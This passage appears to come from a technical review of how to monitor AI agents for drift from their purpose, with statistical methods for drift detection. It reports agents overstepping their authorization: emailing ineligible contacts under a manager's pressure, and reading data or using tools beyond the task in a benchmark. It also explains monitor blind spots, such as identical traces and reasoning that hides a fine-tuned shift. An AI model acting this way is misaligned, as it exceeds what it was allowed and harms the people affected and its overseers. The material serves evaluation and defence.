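Meta tested AlignmentCheck on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material the agent reads. In a set of simulated smartphone tasks, with Llama 4 Maverick as the judge, it detected over 83% of hijacked runs and flagged 2.5% of harmless ones. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark, it cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 2.9%, but the task completion rate also fell, from 47.7% to 43.1%. These detection rates may not apply to less abrupt departures from a task. In one of the prompt injection cases, an agent that was filling a shopping cart suddenly started listing saved apartments,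 which is a far more abrupt change than reading an extra mailbox to improve an email.

OpenAI now runs a monitor on its developer platform that checks whether an agent is interpreting the user's instructions properly. It covers consequential situations, such as accessing or transferring sensitive data and making destructive changes, and reads the model's reasoning as well as its actions. What it can do about a problem depends on how the developer connects to the model:

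| Type of request | Monitored | Can OpenAI stop the conversation? |
|---|---|---|
| Responses API, with a feature that links successive requests | Yes | Yes |
| Responses API, without such a feature | Yes | No, it can only send alerts |
| Chat Completions API | Not by this system | No |

The linking features let the monitor recognise a later request as part of the same conversation, which it must do before it can block the request. The review also runs separately from the agent's work, so the agent may send an email before the monitor flags a problem, and stopping the conversation does not recall the email. OpenAI therefore advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

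A flag is a request for review, not proof of a breach. The alert includes at most a category of concern, and sometimes no reason. OpenAI asks developers to have the user or operator responsible for the task compare the agent's actions with the intended work. The flag is therefore closer to "drifting" than to "violated", and a person who knows the purpose of the work makes the final judgement.

### Whose instruction, and which version

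The designer of a purpose monitor also has to choose which instruction it uses. AlignmentCheck uses the user's original message, but users change their minds. If a customer asks for a refund and then decides on a replacement, an assistant that arranges the replacement is doing its job properly, even though it has moved away from the original message.

*When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) uses "intent drift" for the opposite failure, in which the request changes and the agent keeps to the old one. Claude Opus 4.7 earned full credit on 59% of tasks when the request stayed the same, but on 18% in the hardest condition, where the conversation contained decoys and outdated versions of the request. Adding turns without changing the final request had a much smaller effect. A monitor that compared each action with the first message would miss this mistake.

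A customer-service assistant also serves two parties, the customer and the company. A customer may ask for another person's delivery address when the company has told the assistant to protect it. Refusing departs from the customer's request but serves the company's purpose. A monitor therefore needs the company to specify which instructions take priority.

### What an agent considers and what it does

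Voroshilov studied this kind of conflict using a fictional Hong Kong asset manager with 38 staff and 415 synthetic contact records. An agent running on DeepSeek's chat model had to email quarterly updates, which the firm could lawfully send only to current clients who counted as professional investors and had consented to marketing. In the main dataset, 14 contacts met all three conditions. One version of the agent's standing instructions stated these conditions, while the other said only that the agent helps with client communications and quarterly reporting.

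In the pressured runs, a simulated manager complained about the number of recipients each time the agent said it had finished. In the most forceful message, the manager demanded "a serious number by end of day", but the manager never gave the agent permission to drop a condition.

| Conditions in the instructions | Complaints | Runs that widened the search | Runs that emailed ineligible people because of drift |
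|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | None | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Stated | Three | 15 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Stated | Six | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Not stated | Six | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |

Voroshilov highlights the contrast between 2 and 13 breaching runs, but the two groups of runs had different numbers of complaints. With six complaints in both, the counts were 4 and 13, still too large a difference to put down to chance. In the worst run, the agent emailed 220 people, of whom 14 were eligible and 131 had no demonstrable consent. Milder pressure, in the form of a single request to contact people the firm had not spoken to for a while, did not lead the agent to widen its search in any of five runs.

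The results depend heavily on what the monitor counts as drift. When the conditions are stated and there are three complaints, a monitor that checks sent emails would find drift in 13% of runs, and one that checks searches would find it in 100%. A wider search shows that the agent has considered people outside its task, but not that it will contact them. The agent might search more widely only to explain to the manager why the number is so small. A firm could reasonably label the wider search "drifting" and the improper email "violated".

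The wider search is a much more reliable early warning when the agent does not know the conditions. It preceded improper emails in 13 of 15 runs in that case, compared with 2 or 4 of 15 when the agent knew them. Stopping the agent at every wider search would therefore mostly prevent breaches if it did not know the conditions, but mostly interrupt harmless runs if it did.

The fault was in the choice of recipients, which a reviewer could see only by comparing them with the audience the firm had authorised. Reading the emails one by one would not have revealed it, because each had correct figures and a proper closing. Even without pressure, one to five recipients per run were ineligible because the firm held contradictory duplicate records. Voroshilov counts these as data errors rather than drift, since the agent had searched for the right people.

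The study also gives some support to explicit rules. In one variant, the agent still lacked the conditions, but ordinary software checked them before each email. The agent tried to send between 2 and 12 improper emails per run, and the software blocked them all. In two of these runs the agent reached nobody, so the check prevented the harm but did not ensure that the work got done. When the firm also stated the purpose at every turn and restricted the search tool, the agent never widened its search, and it reached all 14 eligible clients in 13 of 15 runs. Once somebody had written the purpose down as three conditions, the firm did not need a judge to decide whether the agent was serving it.

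The case for the purpose view is stronger when nobody knows which condition the agent will drop. In the main dataset, the agent dropped the investor condition, which raised the pool from 14 people to 94. In another dataset, dropping that condition would have yielded only 19 people, and the agent dropped the consent condition instead in all 15 runs. Voroshilov concludes that the agent drops whichever condition yields the most people when removed and gives no weight to the law. The main dataset does not quite fit this, because dropping consent there would have yielded 140 people. The agent may have given consent some weight until dropping the investor condition would have yielded too few people.

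Voroshilov alone scored the breaches and has a commercial interest in advising firms on AI governance. The study covers one fictional firm and one task, and Voroshilov presents it as proof that the failure can happen, not as an estimate of how often it does.

### Overreach without pressure

Agents can also exceed their purpose when nobody pushes them. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* presents a benchmark of 648 tasks that tests for this, and divides the drift into four types:

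- Data drift is reading information beyond what the task authorises.
- Tool drift is using a tool that the task does not permit.
- Scope drift is doing more than the user requested.
- Time drift is carrying on or making new plans after the work should have ended.

Each task has a permitted route that takes some effort and a tempting shortcut that exceeds the agent's authority. The results of permitted steps contain details that make the shortcut look like a natural next step, but they don't include instructions to take it, which distinguishes the test from prompt injection.

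The researchers ran 13 models on the tasks. The table shows five of them:

| Model | Tasks completed | Runs with drift | Completed without drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 57% | 40% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 93% | 61% | 37% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 92% | 43% | 53% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 83% | 24% | 63% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 27% | 3% | 25% |

Models that completed more tasks generally drifted more, partly because a model that does very little has few chances to overreach. Larger models did not always drift more, since the largest Qwen model drifted less than a much smaller one. At least one run succeeded without drifting on 86% of the tasks analysed, so most tasks did not force agents to drift. However, a human audit of 20 tasks found that the permitted route was feasible in only 70%, so some of the measured drift may come from faulty tasks.

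These rates are a poor guide to how often models drift in ordinary work, because the researchers kept a task only if two trial models drifted in at least two of eight attempts between them. One of the trial models was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so its drift rate, the highest of all, may be partly due to the selection of tasks on which it had already drifted.

Data drift was the most common type for nearly every model. It tended to occur in the first half of a run, while the other three types came later. A company that checked only the final email would therefore miss much of the overreach, including the mailbox search. Adding a separate planning stage lowered the Qwen model's drift rate from 61% to 8%, but the share of its drift-free runs that completed the task fell from 94% to 23%.

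The benchmark defines authority partly by unwritten professional norms, but it detects drift by matching each tool call against a list of unauthorised calls prepared for that task. The scoring is therefore consistent but misses any overreach the designers did not foresee. The results show that agents overreach when tempted, but not whether a judge without the list would detect it.

### The Intent Drift Score

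*Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment*, a 2025 workshop paper, proposes the Intent Drift Score, a single number for how far a conversation has moved from the user's intent. The score combines semantic, structural and temporal signals, which roughly concern what the messages mean, how the steps fit together and how the conversation develops over time. It can be updated as each message arrives, and its correlation with human ratings exceeded 0.82.

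Any such combination needs weights, which can decide whether a mainly semantic failure, such as answering the wrong question, looks worse than a mainly structural one, such as answering every question in a muddled order. The reported correlation supports the score as a whole, but it does not establish how much each signal should count for a particular company. A retailer would have to check the weights against ratings of its own conversations from people who know what its assistant is for.

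The score is also "prefix-monotone", which means it can never fall as a conversation gets longer. If the assistant strays from a question about a late parcel and then returns to it, the score stays at least as high as it was during the detour. The score therefore works better as a permanent record of past drift than as a measure of current drift.

*Drift No More?* (2025) describes drift as something a conversation can recover from. It measures drift as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between a model and a reference model that stays consistent with the goal, and treats this divergence as a random process that settles around a stable level. If conversations behave this way, a long one isn't necessarily further from its purpose than a short one, and a drift score that can only rise will make some recovered conversations look worse than they are.

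### Identical records, different purposes

A more basic objection is that the record may not contain the purpose, or may not show whether the agent served it. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof of this objection, starting with a comparison to bibliography entries. A complete-looking entry may refer to a real paper or an invented one, and readers can't tell which from the citing paper alone, so someone has to search the literature.

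Their main example concerns a coding agent whose goal is to update one service, which can be called A. The agent can reach the service only through an alias, a name that the deployment system translates into an actual destination. In environment E the alias leads to A. In environment E′ it leads to a different service, B. The agent runs the same program, receives the same inputs and sees the same responses in both, so its complete internal record σ is identical. Li and colleagues write δ for the amount of drift:

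δ(σ, E) = 0, but δ(σ, E′) > 0

A monitor M that reads only the record gives the same answer, M(σ), in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them. Using a stronger judge or adding a second monitor that reads the same record would not help.

The proof assumes that two runs that could both actually occur share the same record although only one has drifted, and that the monitor has no information beyond that record and its own fixed settings. The first assumption does not hold everywhere. Li and colleagues stress that an operator has to establish it for each deployment, and that it does not follow just because a person outside the system set the goal.

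Authenticated information about which service the alias reaches would solve the problem in the example. If Z is any added information, a correct yes/no verdict is possible exactly when all runs with the same σ and Z have the same true answer. Z must therefore differ between the two cases. Adding more of the agent's own reasoning would not help, because the agent reasons identically in both.

*Goal-Drift Probes* describes simple classifiers that read a small Qwen model's internal activations and predict, three steps ahead, whether it will fail a household task. They reached an AUROC of 0.989. Part of this score could reflect task difficulty, since the activations also indicate which task the agent has, although the signal carried over to task types absent from training. Such probes may detect a lost goal that the text of a trace does not show. They could not settle the alias example, because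 the activations would be the same in both environments.

The agent in the alias example arguably has not changed its purpose. It tries to update A in both environments, but in one of them the deployment system sends the update to the wrong place. Li and colleagues count this as drift because they define the goal by what it refers to in the world. If drift is defined more narrowly as adopting another aim, the example shows a mistaken target instead. The argument still applies to any monitor that sees less than the agent does, because two agents with different aims may leave the same visible trace.

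The problem also affects explicit rules. Suppose the retail assistant emails account data to the address on file, which may still belong to the account holder or may now be controlled by a former partner. The traces are identical in both cases, but only the second email breaks the hard criterion. A rule that compares the recipient with the address on file passes both. A separate identity check, such as a code sent to a verified phone, would distinguish them.

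The proof rules out only a monitor that always gives a correct yes/no answer. If the alias leads to the right service in 999 of 1,000 runs, a monitor that always reports "no drift" is wrong once, which may be tolerable for a minor update. The monitor could also answer "cannot tell", as the middle verdict of the rule-based view allows.

A machine can also supply the added information, such as an authenticated identity. The paper's claim that human judgement is indispensable rests on a separate argument, that only people or institutions have the authority to set and revise the goals of systems that serve them.

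Because outside checks cost time, Li and colleagues also calculate how far apart they can be. If each step is correct with probability at least p when all earlier steps were correct, then L steps are all correct with probability at least p^L. To keep this above a target τ, the longest permissible interval is:

L* = ⌊ln τ / ln p⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. With p = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, the interval is 13 steps, and with p = 0.99 it is 68. An operator would have to measure p for the task and add a check before any irreversible action. For the retail assistant, checking just before an email is sent matters more than the number of steps since the last check.

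### The four situations judged by purpose

In situation A, the chatty assistant still answers customers' questions, so a purpose monitor would report "aligned". The label could change for a customer who had asked for a brief answer, or for the whole system if the company had told the assistant to sound formal.

Situation B, where the number of customers who did not hear the next step rose from four to eight, is hard to express on this view. A judge would probably call the eight conversations incomplete rather than misdirected, and report "aligned". It has no natural way to use the rise, because it compares each conversation with its own request. It might detect the assistant closing conversations early for some purpose of its own, but the two counts do not show that.

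The purpose view adds the customer's request as a new basis for judging situation C, where the assistant has looked up account data and started an email that has no recipient yet. If the customer asked for a copy of her order history, both steps serve the request and the label is "aligned". If she asked when the shop closes, the lookup was already unnecessary, and a monitor could report "drifting" before the email had a recipient, without estimating how often such emails go wrong.

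This view seems made for situation D, but two purpose monitors could still disagree about it. A customer who asks where her parcel is would probably expect the assistant to contact the courier. She might not expect it to write to her household, even if this resolves the matter sooner. AlignmentCheck would probably pass both messages, because both are related to the request. Under the definition of scope drift, the message to the household could count as drift because she did not ask for it. Nobody can tell from the trace which reading she would accept. The company could ask her, or it could write the missing criterion, a rule for all customers about whom the assistant may contact.

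## Telling drift from ordinary variation

In situation B, the assistant failed to name the next step for four of 200 sampled customers last week and for eight of 200 this week. The assistant may have become worse, or its failure rate may be unchanged and this week's sample may happen to include more failures. The difference doesn't matter under the rule-based view, which only compares each count with the limit of ten. A baseline monitor has to distinguish between the two explanations before reporting that the assistant has changed, and a forecasting method has to do so before extending the rise into next week.

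Research on drift often treats a measured change as real drift. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, objects that most studies report single rates without the error analysis needed to interpret them. The alternative is to treat a change as noise until it exceeds the spread that an unchanged system produces, but then real changes smaller than that go unreported.

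### Four failures, then eight

The failure rates are 2% and 4%, so the measured change is 2 percentage points. Its standard error, which is roughly the size of a typical chance difference, depends on the two rates p₁ and p₂ and on the number n of customers sampled each week:

SE = √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n] = √[(0.0196 + 0.0384)/200] ≈ 0.017

The standard error is 1.7 points. A difference is significant at the 5% level only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, here about 3.3 points, because an unchanged assistant would produce a difference that large only 5% of the time. The rise in situation B is 1.2 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 24% of the time.

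This doesn't show that the assistant is unchanged. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 1.3 points to a rise of 5.3, so the failure rate may have more than tripled. The test also has little power, meaning a low chance of detecting a change that did happen. If the true rate had doubled from 2% to 4%, two samples of 200 would reveal it only about 22% of the time. For 80% power, each week's sample would need

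n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0196 + 0.0384)/0.02² ≈ 1,140

conversations. With 200, the smallest rise from 2% that the test would detect 80% of the time is about 6 points, to a failure rate of 8%. The limit is 5%, so by then the assistant would probably have broken the soft criterion already, and comparing one week with the next adds little to simply checking the limit. The company could pool six weeks before a suspected change and six weeks after it, which gives 1,200 conversations on each side, but it would get its answer six weeks late.

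Detecting a change in the rate of rarer failures takes even larger samples. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each version of a model. A company therefore can't expect to detect a small rise in disclosures of account data by comparing rates, though for a hard criterion it only has to find a single disclosure.

### Fifty-two chances of a false alarm

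A monitor does not run its test once. If the company tests the assistant every week at the 5% level, using independent samples, and the assistant never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 0.93

One criterion would produce an average of 2.6 false alarms a year, and twenty criteria would produce 52, or one a week. If the company instead compares every week with the same baseline sample, the tests are no longer independent. A baseline week with unusually few failures makes all later weeks look worse, so false alarms come in long runs.

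More frequent checks produce more false alarms. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) notes that daily checks at the 5% level will almost certainly produce false alarms within a year. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured the effect on streams of scores from a language-model judge. A rolling z-test, which compares the recent average with a baseline after every new score, raised a false alarm on 75% of drift-free streams in one dataset and 67% in another. Where the judge did change, the alarm came before the change in 16 of 60 streams in the first dataset and 10 of 60 in the second.

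The simplest way to keep the chance of any false alarm in the year to 5% or less is to divide that 5% among the 52 weekly tests. Each test then requires a change of 3.3 standard errors, instead of 1.96, to raise an alarm. But detecting a doubling from 2% to 4% then requires about 2,500 conversations a week, and the company has to decide in advance how often it will test.

### Tests that accumulate evidence

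A weekly test discards the evidence from earlier weeks, while a cumulative test carries it forward. Suppose the company knows that the assistant normally fails 2% of the time and wants to detect a rise to 4%. A failure is twice as likely at 4% as at 2%, so the monitor doubles a running score for every failure. A success is slightly less likely at 4%, so the monitor multiplies the score by 0.96/0.98 for every success. The score starts at 1. Over a week of 200 conversations, four failures multiply it by 0.28 and eight failures by 4.9:

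| Week | Failures | Score | Score that never falls below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.28 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 1.4 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 8 | 6.7 | 24 |
| 4 | 8 | 33 | 117 |

The plain score is an anytime-valid test. As long as the true rate is 2%, each conversation leaves the score unchanged on average, and by Ville's inequality there is at most a 5% chance that it will ever reach 20. The company can therefore raise an alarm at 20 and check the score as often as it likes without increasing the chance of a false alarm beyond 5%. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) uses tests of this kind to monitor social media posts about ChatGPT, and allows them to be restarted when a new model comes out. Each restart brings its own chance of a false alarm.

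The score in the last column is a cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, written with products instead of the usual sums of logarithms. It passes 20 a week earlier because the good first week doesn't lower its later values. Even if the system never changes, the test will eventually raise a false alarm, and a threshold of 20 guarantees only that the first false alarm takes at least 20 weeks on average. Raising the threshold to 520 extends that minimum average to ten years, but the monitor would then need four weeks with eight failures each to raise an alarm. Xie describes this trade-off between false alarms and delay as the central problem of monitoring a language model for change.

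Both scores depend on the change the company wants to detect. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025), which applies a CUSUM to image classifiers, notes that the user has to specify this change in advance. In the example, the score tends to fall at any failure rate below about 2.9%, so the monitor would rarely detect a rise from 2% to 2.5%.

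The scores also treat the baseline rate as known. Four failures among 200 customers are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.8% to 5%. If the true rate had been 4% all along, both scores would rise even if the assistant had not changed. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes a monitor with a poorly chosen baseline. It tracked the share of low-confidence outputs, which was 6.1% in the calibration data and 7.3% in live traffic without drift, and it raised an alarm on all 90 versions of that traffic. The two shares did differ, but the difference was part of normal operation.

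Some monitors adjust their own threshold until the share of alarms matches a target. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) shows that these monitors also adjust to real faults. If the outputs shift permanently by δ and the threshold adjusts in steps of size η, the shift produces about δ/η extra alarms in total. A shift of 0.5 with steps of 0.1 therefore produces about five extra alarms. By then the threshold has moved to match the shift, so the alarm rate is back on target even though the fault remains.

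### Confidence sequences

An anytime-valid method can also report a range instead of an alarm. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for one look at the data. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, from Lₜ to Uₜ at step t, that all contain the true average Eₜ at the same time with high probability:

P(Lₜ ≤ Eₜ ≤ Uₜ for every t) ≥ 1 − δ

*Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) uses such sequences to check a formal model of a system, not a language model. "Alignment" here means how well a probabilistic model, such as a Markov chain, predicts the system's next state. The paper tests the monitor on eight Markov chains. When a model was severely distorted, the monitor needed an average of 29 to 52 observations to detect that the true chain predicted better. With slight noise, the result was still inconclusive after 1,000 observations in three of the eight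 cases.

The guarantee requires wider intervals. For an assistant that fails 4% of the time, the formula gives a margin of about 9.8 points after 200 conversations, compared with 2.7 for an ordinary interval. After a year of weekly samples of that size, the margins are about 0.9 and 0.4 points. The sequence also estimates the average failure rate since monitoring began, which changes slowly. If the failure rate doubles from 2% to 4% in week 40, the average at the end of that week is only 2.05%.

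How much power an anytime-valid test gives up depends on the test it is compared with. Li compared one with a Page–Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM, after replacing the judge with a version whose average scores were at most 0.07 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Both tests kept false alarms below 10%. The anytime-valid test detected the new judge in 97% of streams in one dataset and 83% in the other. The Page–Hinkley test detected it in 8% and 40%, and needed 60 drift-free streams to set its threshold. In the first dataset, though, the anytime-valid test took a median of 498 items after the change to detect it.

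### How little one conversation shows

Statistical tests have even less to work with when the monitor watches a single conversation. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, studied dialogues of 100 turns in which a model had to keep track of something like a budget or a warehouse's stock, and every turn had one correct answer. For a monitor that averages the last W answers in each of m dialogues, the smallest drop in accuracy it can detect is approximately

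δ = (z₁₋α σ₀ + z_β σ₁)/√(mW)

where σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single answer before and after the drop, and the z values come from the normal distribution for a false-alarm rate α and a power β. With 80% accuracy before the drop, a window of 20 answers, a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, one dialogue can reveal a drop of 24 points, six dialogues a drop of 10, and eighteen a drop of 5. If the monitor looks at 67 successive turns and divides the 5% among them, these figures rise to 38, 15 and 9 points.

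Şenol's simulated monitors did worse than this formula predicts. With one dialogue, they reached 80% detection only when accuracy dropped by about 50 points, whereas the planned increases in difficulty lowered it by 10 to 30. Pooling conversations is therefore the main remedy, and it suits the retail company, which already samples 200 customers. It can't help in situation C, where the monitor has to judge one unfinished run.

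In some dialogues, the signal moved in the wrong direction. With the whole conversation in its context, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% in the first five turns to 8% in the last twenty. Over the same period, the similarity in wording between repeated replies rose from 0.94 to 0.98, so a monitor that treats similar wording as a good sign would have raised no alarm. Agreement between the repeated answers fell from 0.79 to 0.64, but slowly and long after most of the accuracy was lost. Neither more data nor a better threshold would fix this, because accuracy began to fall in the first turns, before the monitor had a sound baseline.

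### How much an unchanged model varies

All these tests need an estimate of ordinary variation. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent the same prompts to two models 20 or 30 times without changing anything. One was GPT-4o-mini, which ran on its supplier's computers, and the other was Llama 3.1 8B, which ran locally. The experiment used two temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and also tested prompts with small changes in wording. The table shows the number of distinct answers as a share of all runs:

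| Model | Temperature | Same prompt | Reworded prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.7 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

GPT-4o-mini produced about seven different texts in 30 runs at temperature 0, where many users expect identical answers. At temperature 0.7, nearly every answer was different. Rewording the prompt more than doubled the variety at temperature 0, so a null test that repeats identical prompts will underestimate the variation in answers to real customers, who phrase their questions differently.

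Nicholson compared only the wording of the answers, so two replies that give the same delivery date in different words would count as different. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how often an unchanged assistant would meet a criterion. The two models also ran on different systems, so any difference between their results could come from the models, the systems or both.

A comparison of scores comes closer to what a monitor measures. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, asked five chatbot configurations to rate the long-term effects of 40 actions by US presidents on a scale from −5 to +5. Each configuration answered twice a day for 30 days through its ordinary chat interface, in September and October 2026. The average differences between two ratings of the same action were as follows:

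| Ratings compared | Average difference in points |
|---|---|
| Same chatbot, same day | 0.27 to 0.39 (Mistral 0.55) |
| Same chatbot, consecutive days | 0.08 to 0.20 more than on the same day |
| Same chatbot, 25 days apart | 0.46 to 0.62 (Mistral about 1.0) |
| Different chatbots, same day | 0.67 to 0.88 (two settings of Claude Opus 0.38) |

The jump between days probably isn't drift. Both runs on a given day listed the actions in the same order, but the order changed the next day. Vasilyev thinks the new order is the most likely cause, but the design can't fully separate its effect from that of a day passing. A company that measured ordinary variation by running its tests twice in a row could underestimate it in the same way and wrongly report drift the next day.

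The study also detected three real changes in the services. Mistral's ratings moved closer to zero and its stated confidence dropped by about a point on 27 September, when the account moved to a new interface. Claude Sonnet wrote longer comments on six days when it also reported a different knowledge cutoff. For unknown reasons, Claude Opus gave more neutral ratings on five days in the week before its successor appeared, then returned to normal. Vasilyev identified those five days by looking at the data, which makes a chance pattern easier to find. However, 11 of 12 measures still differed significantly between all days before the successor's release and all days after it.

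Mistral's ratings changed mostly in one step, but averaging over pairs of days made the change look gradual. The further apart two days were, the more likely they were to fall on opposite sides of the step, so the average difference between their ratings grew steadily with the gap. An operator who sees such a curve might look for a slow change in customers' questions when the cause was a single update.

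### Kaplan's instrument

Kaplan treats a test for drift like a laboratory scale, which people must check against itself and against known weights before trusting it. The test uses fixed questions rather than live traffic to measure a model's disposition, meaning its stable behavioral tendencies.

One set of 30 questions, called stems, tests self-interest, for example whether the model declines resources its task does not need. Another 30 stems test whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each stem has six paraphrases. A third set has 35 harmful requests without paraphrases. A second language model, the classifier, labels each reply, and drift is the change in the share of aligned replies. Answers to paraphrases of the same question tend to agree, so the 180 replies in each of the first two sets are not 180 independent pieces of evidence. Kaplan therefore estimates the uncertainty by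 resampling whole stems. Treating all replies as independent would have understated the variance of a comparison by a factor of up to three. The retail company has the same problem if 30 customers ask about one courier strike, since the assistant may fail all of them for the same reason.

The null test compares two samples of answers from the same model. Across 40 versions of the models, the two samples typically differed by about 3 points on self-interest. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, which is what chance alone would produce. The closest earlier equivalent Kaplan found is in the 2023 comparison of ChatGPT versions by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who reported that the same version gave different answers on 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions.

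Kaplan tested whether the instrument responds to real drift by creating drift of known strength. Kaplan further trained two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from 0% to 100%. The reference was the version trained only on correct answers rather than the original model, because even harmless training can change behaviour. Qwen's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 31 percentage points after training on correct advice alone, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off.

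In a comparison on self-interest, the models' own randomness accounted for 73% to 96% of the variability, while inconsistent labels from the classifier accounted for 2% to 16%. Asking more questions would therefore improve precision more than using a better classifier would. These percentages cover only random inconsistency, so they don't include errors the classifier makes every time.

The smallest detectable drift is 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84, as in the calculation for situation B). On self-interest, this was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, because the model gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time and so varied little. It was 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama, and 11 to 23 points for the harmful requests. Halving any of these figures would take four times as many stems.

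When the instrument finds no drift, it gives a bound on how much drift it could have missed. The bound is the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. For Qwen trained on 75% harmful answers, with reasoning on, the bound is 2.9 points. For the version trained on 25% harmful answers, with reasoning off, it is 9.2 points, so the test was too weak to decide whether that model had drifted.

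The bound of 2.9 points is somewhat optimistic because, as Kaplan acknowledges, it leaves out variation between servers. Readings of the same unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers, and the comparison behind the bound used different servers. A company that reruns its tests after moving to another server could see a change as large as the smallest drift the instrument is supposed to detect.

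A monitor that averages many criteria into a single state can also hide a failure. In an earlier trial, fully harmful training did not detectably change the overall score across seven dimensions, although self-interest had worsened by about 18 points.

### A shift hidden by reasoning

The main finding concerns Qwen, which can reason step by step before answering. The table shows the change in aligned answers on self-interest, in percentage points, compared with training on correct advice alone:

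| Share of harmful answers in training | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama, which has no reasoning phase | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

The version trained on 75% harmful answers looked the same as the reference with reasoning on, but gave 30 points fewer aligned answers with reasoning off. Its internal activations had also moved 71% of the way towards those of the fully harmful version, which suggests that the training had changed the model and that reasoning kept the change out of its answers.

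In a separate experiment with the 75% version, a little reasoning hid most of the shift, which was 21 points without reasoning and 5 points after at most 256 tokens of it (a few sentences, often unfinished). Replacing the reasoning with meaningless text, such as repeated dots, appeared to hide about half as much of the shift, but that estimate is less certain. The written reasoning was aligned about as often as the answers, so the model didn't seem to be concealing bad intentions.

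Kaplan offers three explanations, which may all be partly true. The harmful training contained no reasoning, so it may mainly have changed how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also let the original safety training influence the answer again. Finally, reasoning brings every version close to 100% aligned, which leaves less room for differences between them, though this can't explain a 30-point gap.

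Whether the 75% version has "drifted" depends on what the label describes. When a monitor of outputs reports no change, that result applies only to the configuration it tested. The report is correct as long as reasoning stays on, since customers would receive the same kinds of answers as before. But operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money. If the retail company did so, the drift could appear at once, and the company might blame the new setting for a change that happened during training.

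It is unclear how far these results extend. The experiments cover two small open models, and Kaplan induced the drift on purpose, with far more harmful data than a company would normally use. The experiments did not include an ordinary supplier's update or a model that deliberately hides drift. Two language-model judges also rated the questions 6 out of 7 on average for how likely they were to come from a test, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently with real customers. Among the questions on self-interest, those that looked most like tests did not show more or less drift than the others. This is reassuring for this experiment, but it does not show how a model that tries to pass tests would behave.

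### What must accompany the label

A monitor that reports "drifting" has to state how often it reports the same thing about an unchanged system. The null test behind that figure must match normal operation, including the sample sizes (the mismatch that caused the false flags in *Recursive Governance*), the variety of prompts, the servers and the number of looks. It must also be large enough. If a monitor raises no alarm on n drift-free streams, Şenol gives the highest false-alarm rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, as

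1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When a monitor raises no alarms, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its alarm rate is 78% for two streams and 22% for twelve. A company would need 59 streams without an alarm to claim a rate below 5% at the same confidence level.

Reports from the monitor also have to give the smallest change it can detect, the probability of detecting it, and how long detection takes. Otherwise "aligned" may mean only that the monitor is too insensitive to detect a change. One way to check is to insert a known change, such as deleting the next step from replies, and see whether the alarm goes off. Şenol found that one detector had never raised an alarm because of a programming error, and that the main monitor could not raise one before turn 40, although the first planned change came at turn 34.

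For situation B, the company could report that it found no significant change, that chance differences between such samples are typically about 1.7 points, and that it would probably miss a rise of less than 6 points. In Kaplan's terms, the bound on "no change" is 4.8 points. A manager could then see that the data support neither "drifting" nor "unchanged", and decide whether a larger sample is worth collecting.

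Larger samples make even trivial changes statistically significant. In situation A, a count of exclamation marks across thousands of replies would clearly show that the assistant has become chattier, but the company might not mind. The company therefore has to choose the smallest change that matters, then collect enough data to detect it. Situation D needs almost no statistics, because the baseline contains no messages to couriers or household members.

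## How often the assigned state is wrong

A null test shows how often a monitor reports a change in a system that has not changed, but not how often it misses a violation or reports one that never happened. The latter two errors come mostly from the judge or the rules that assess each output, and a monitor with three states has more ways to make them than a monitor with two.

### Six kinds of error

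| True state | Reported "aligned" | Reported "drifting" | Reported "violated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Correct | Unnecessary review | Unnecessary stop |
| Drifting | Missed drift | Correct | Overstated drift |
| Violated | Missed violation | Understated violation | Correct |

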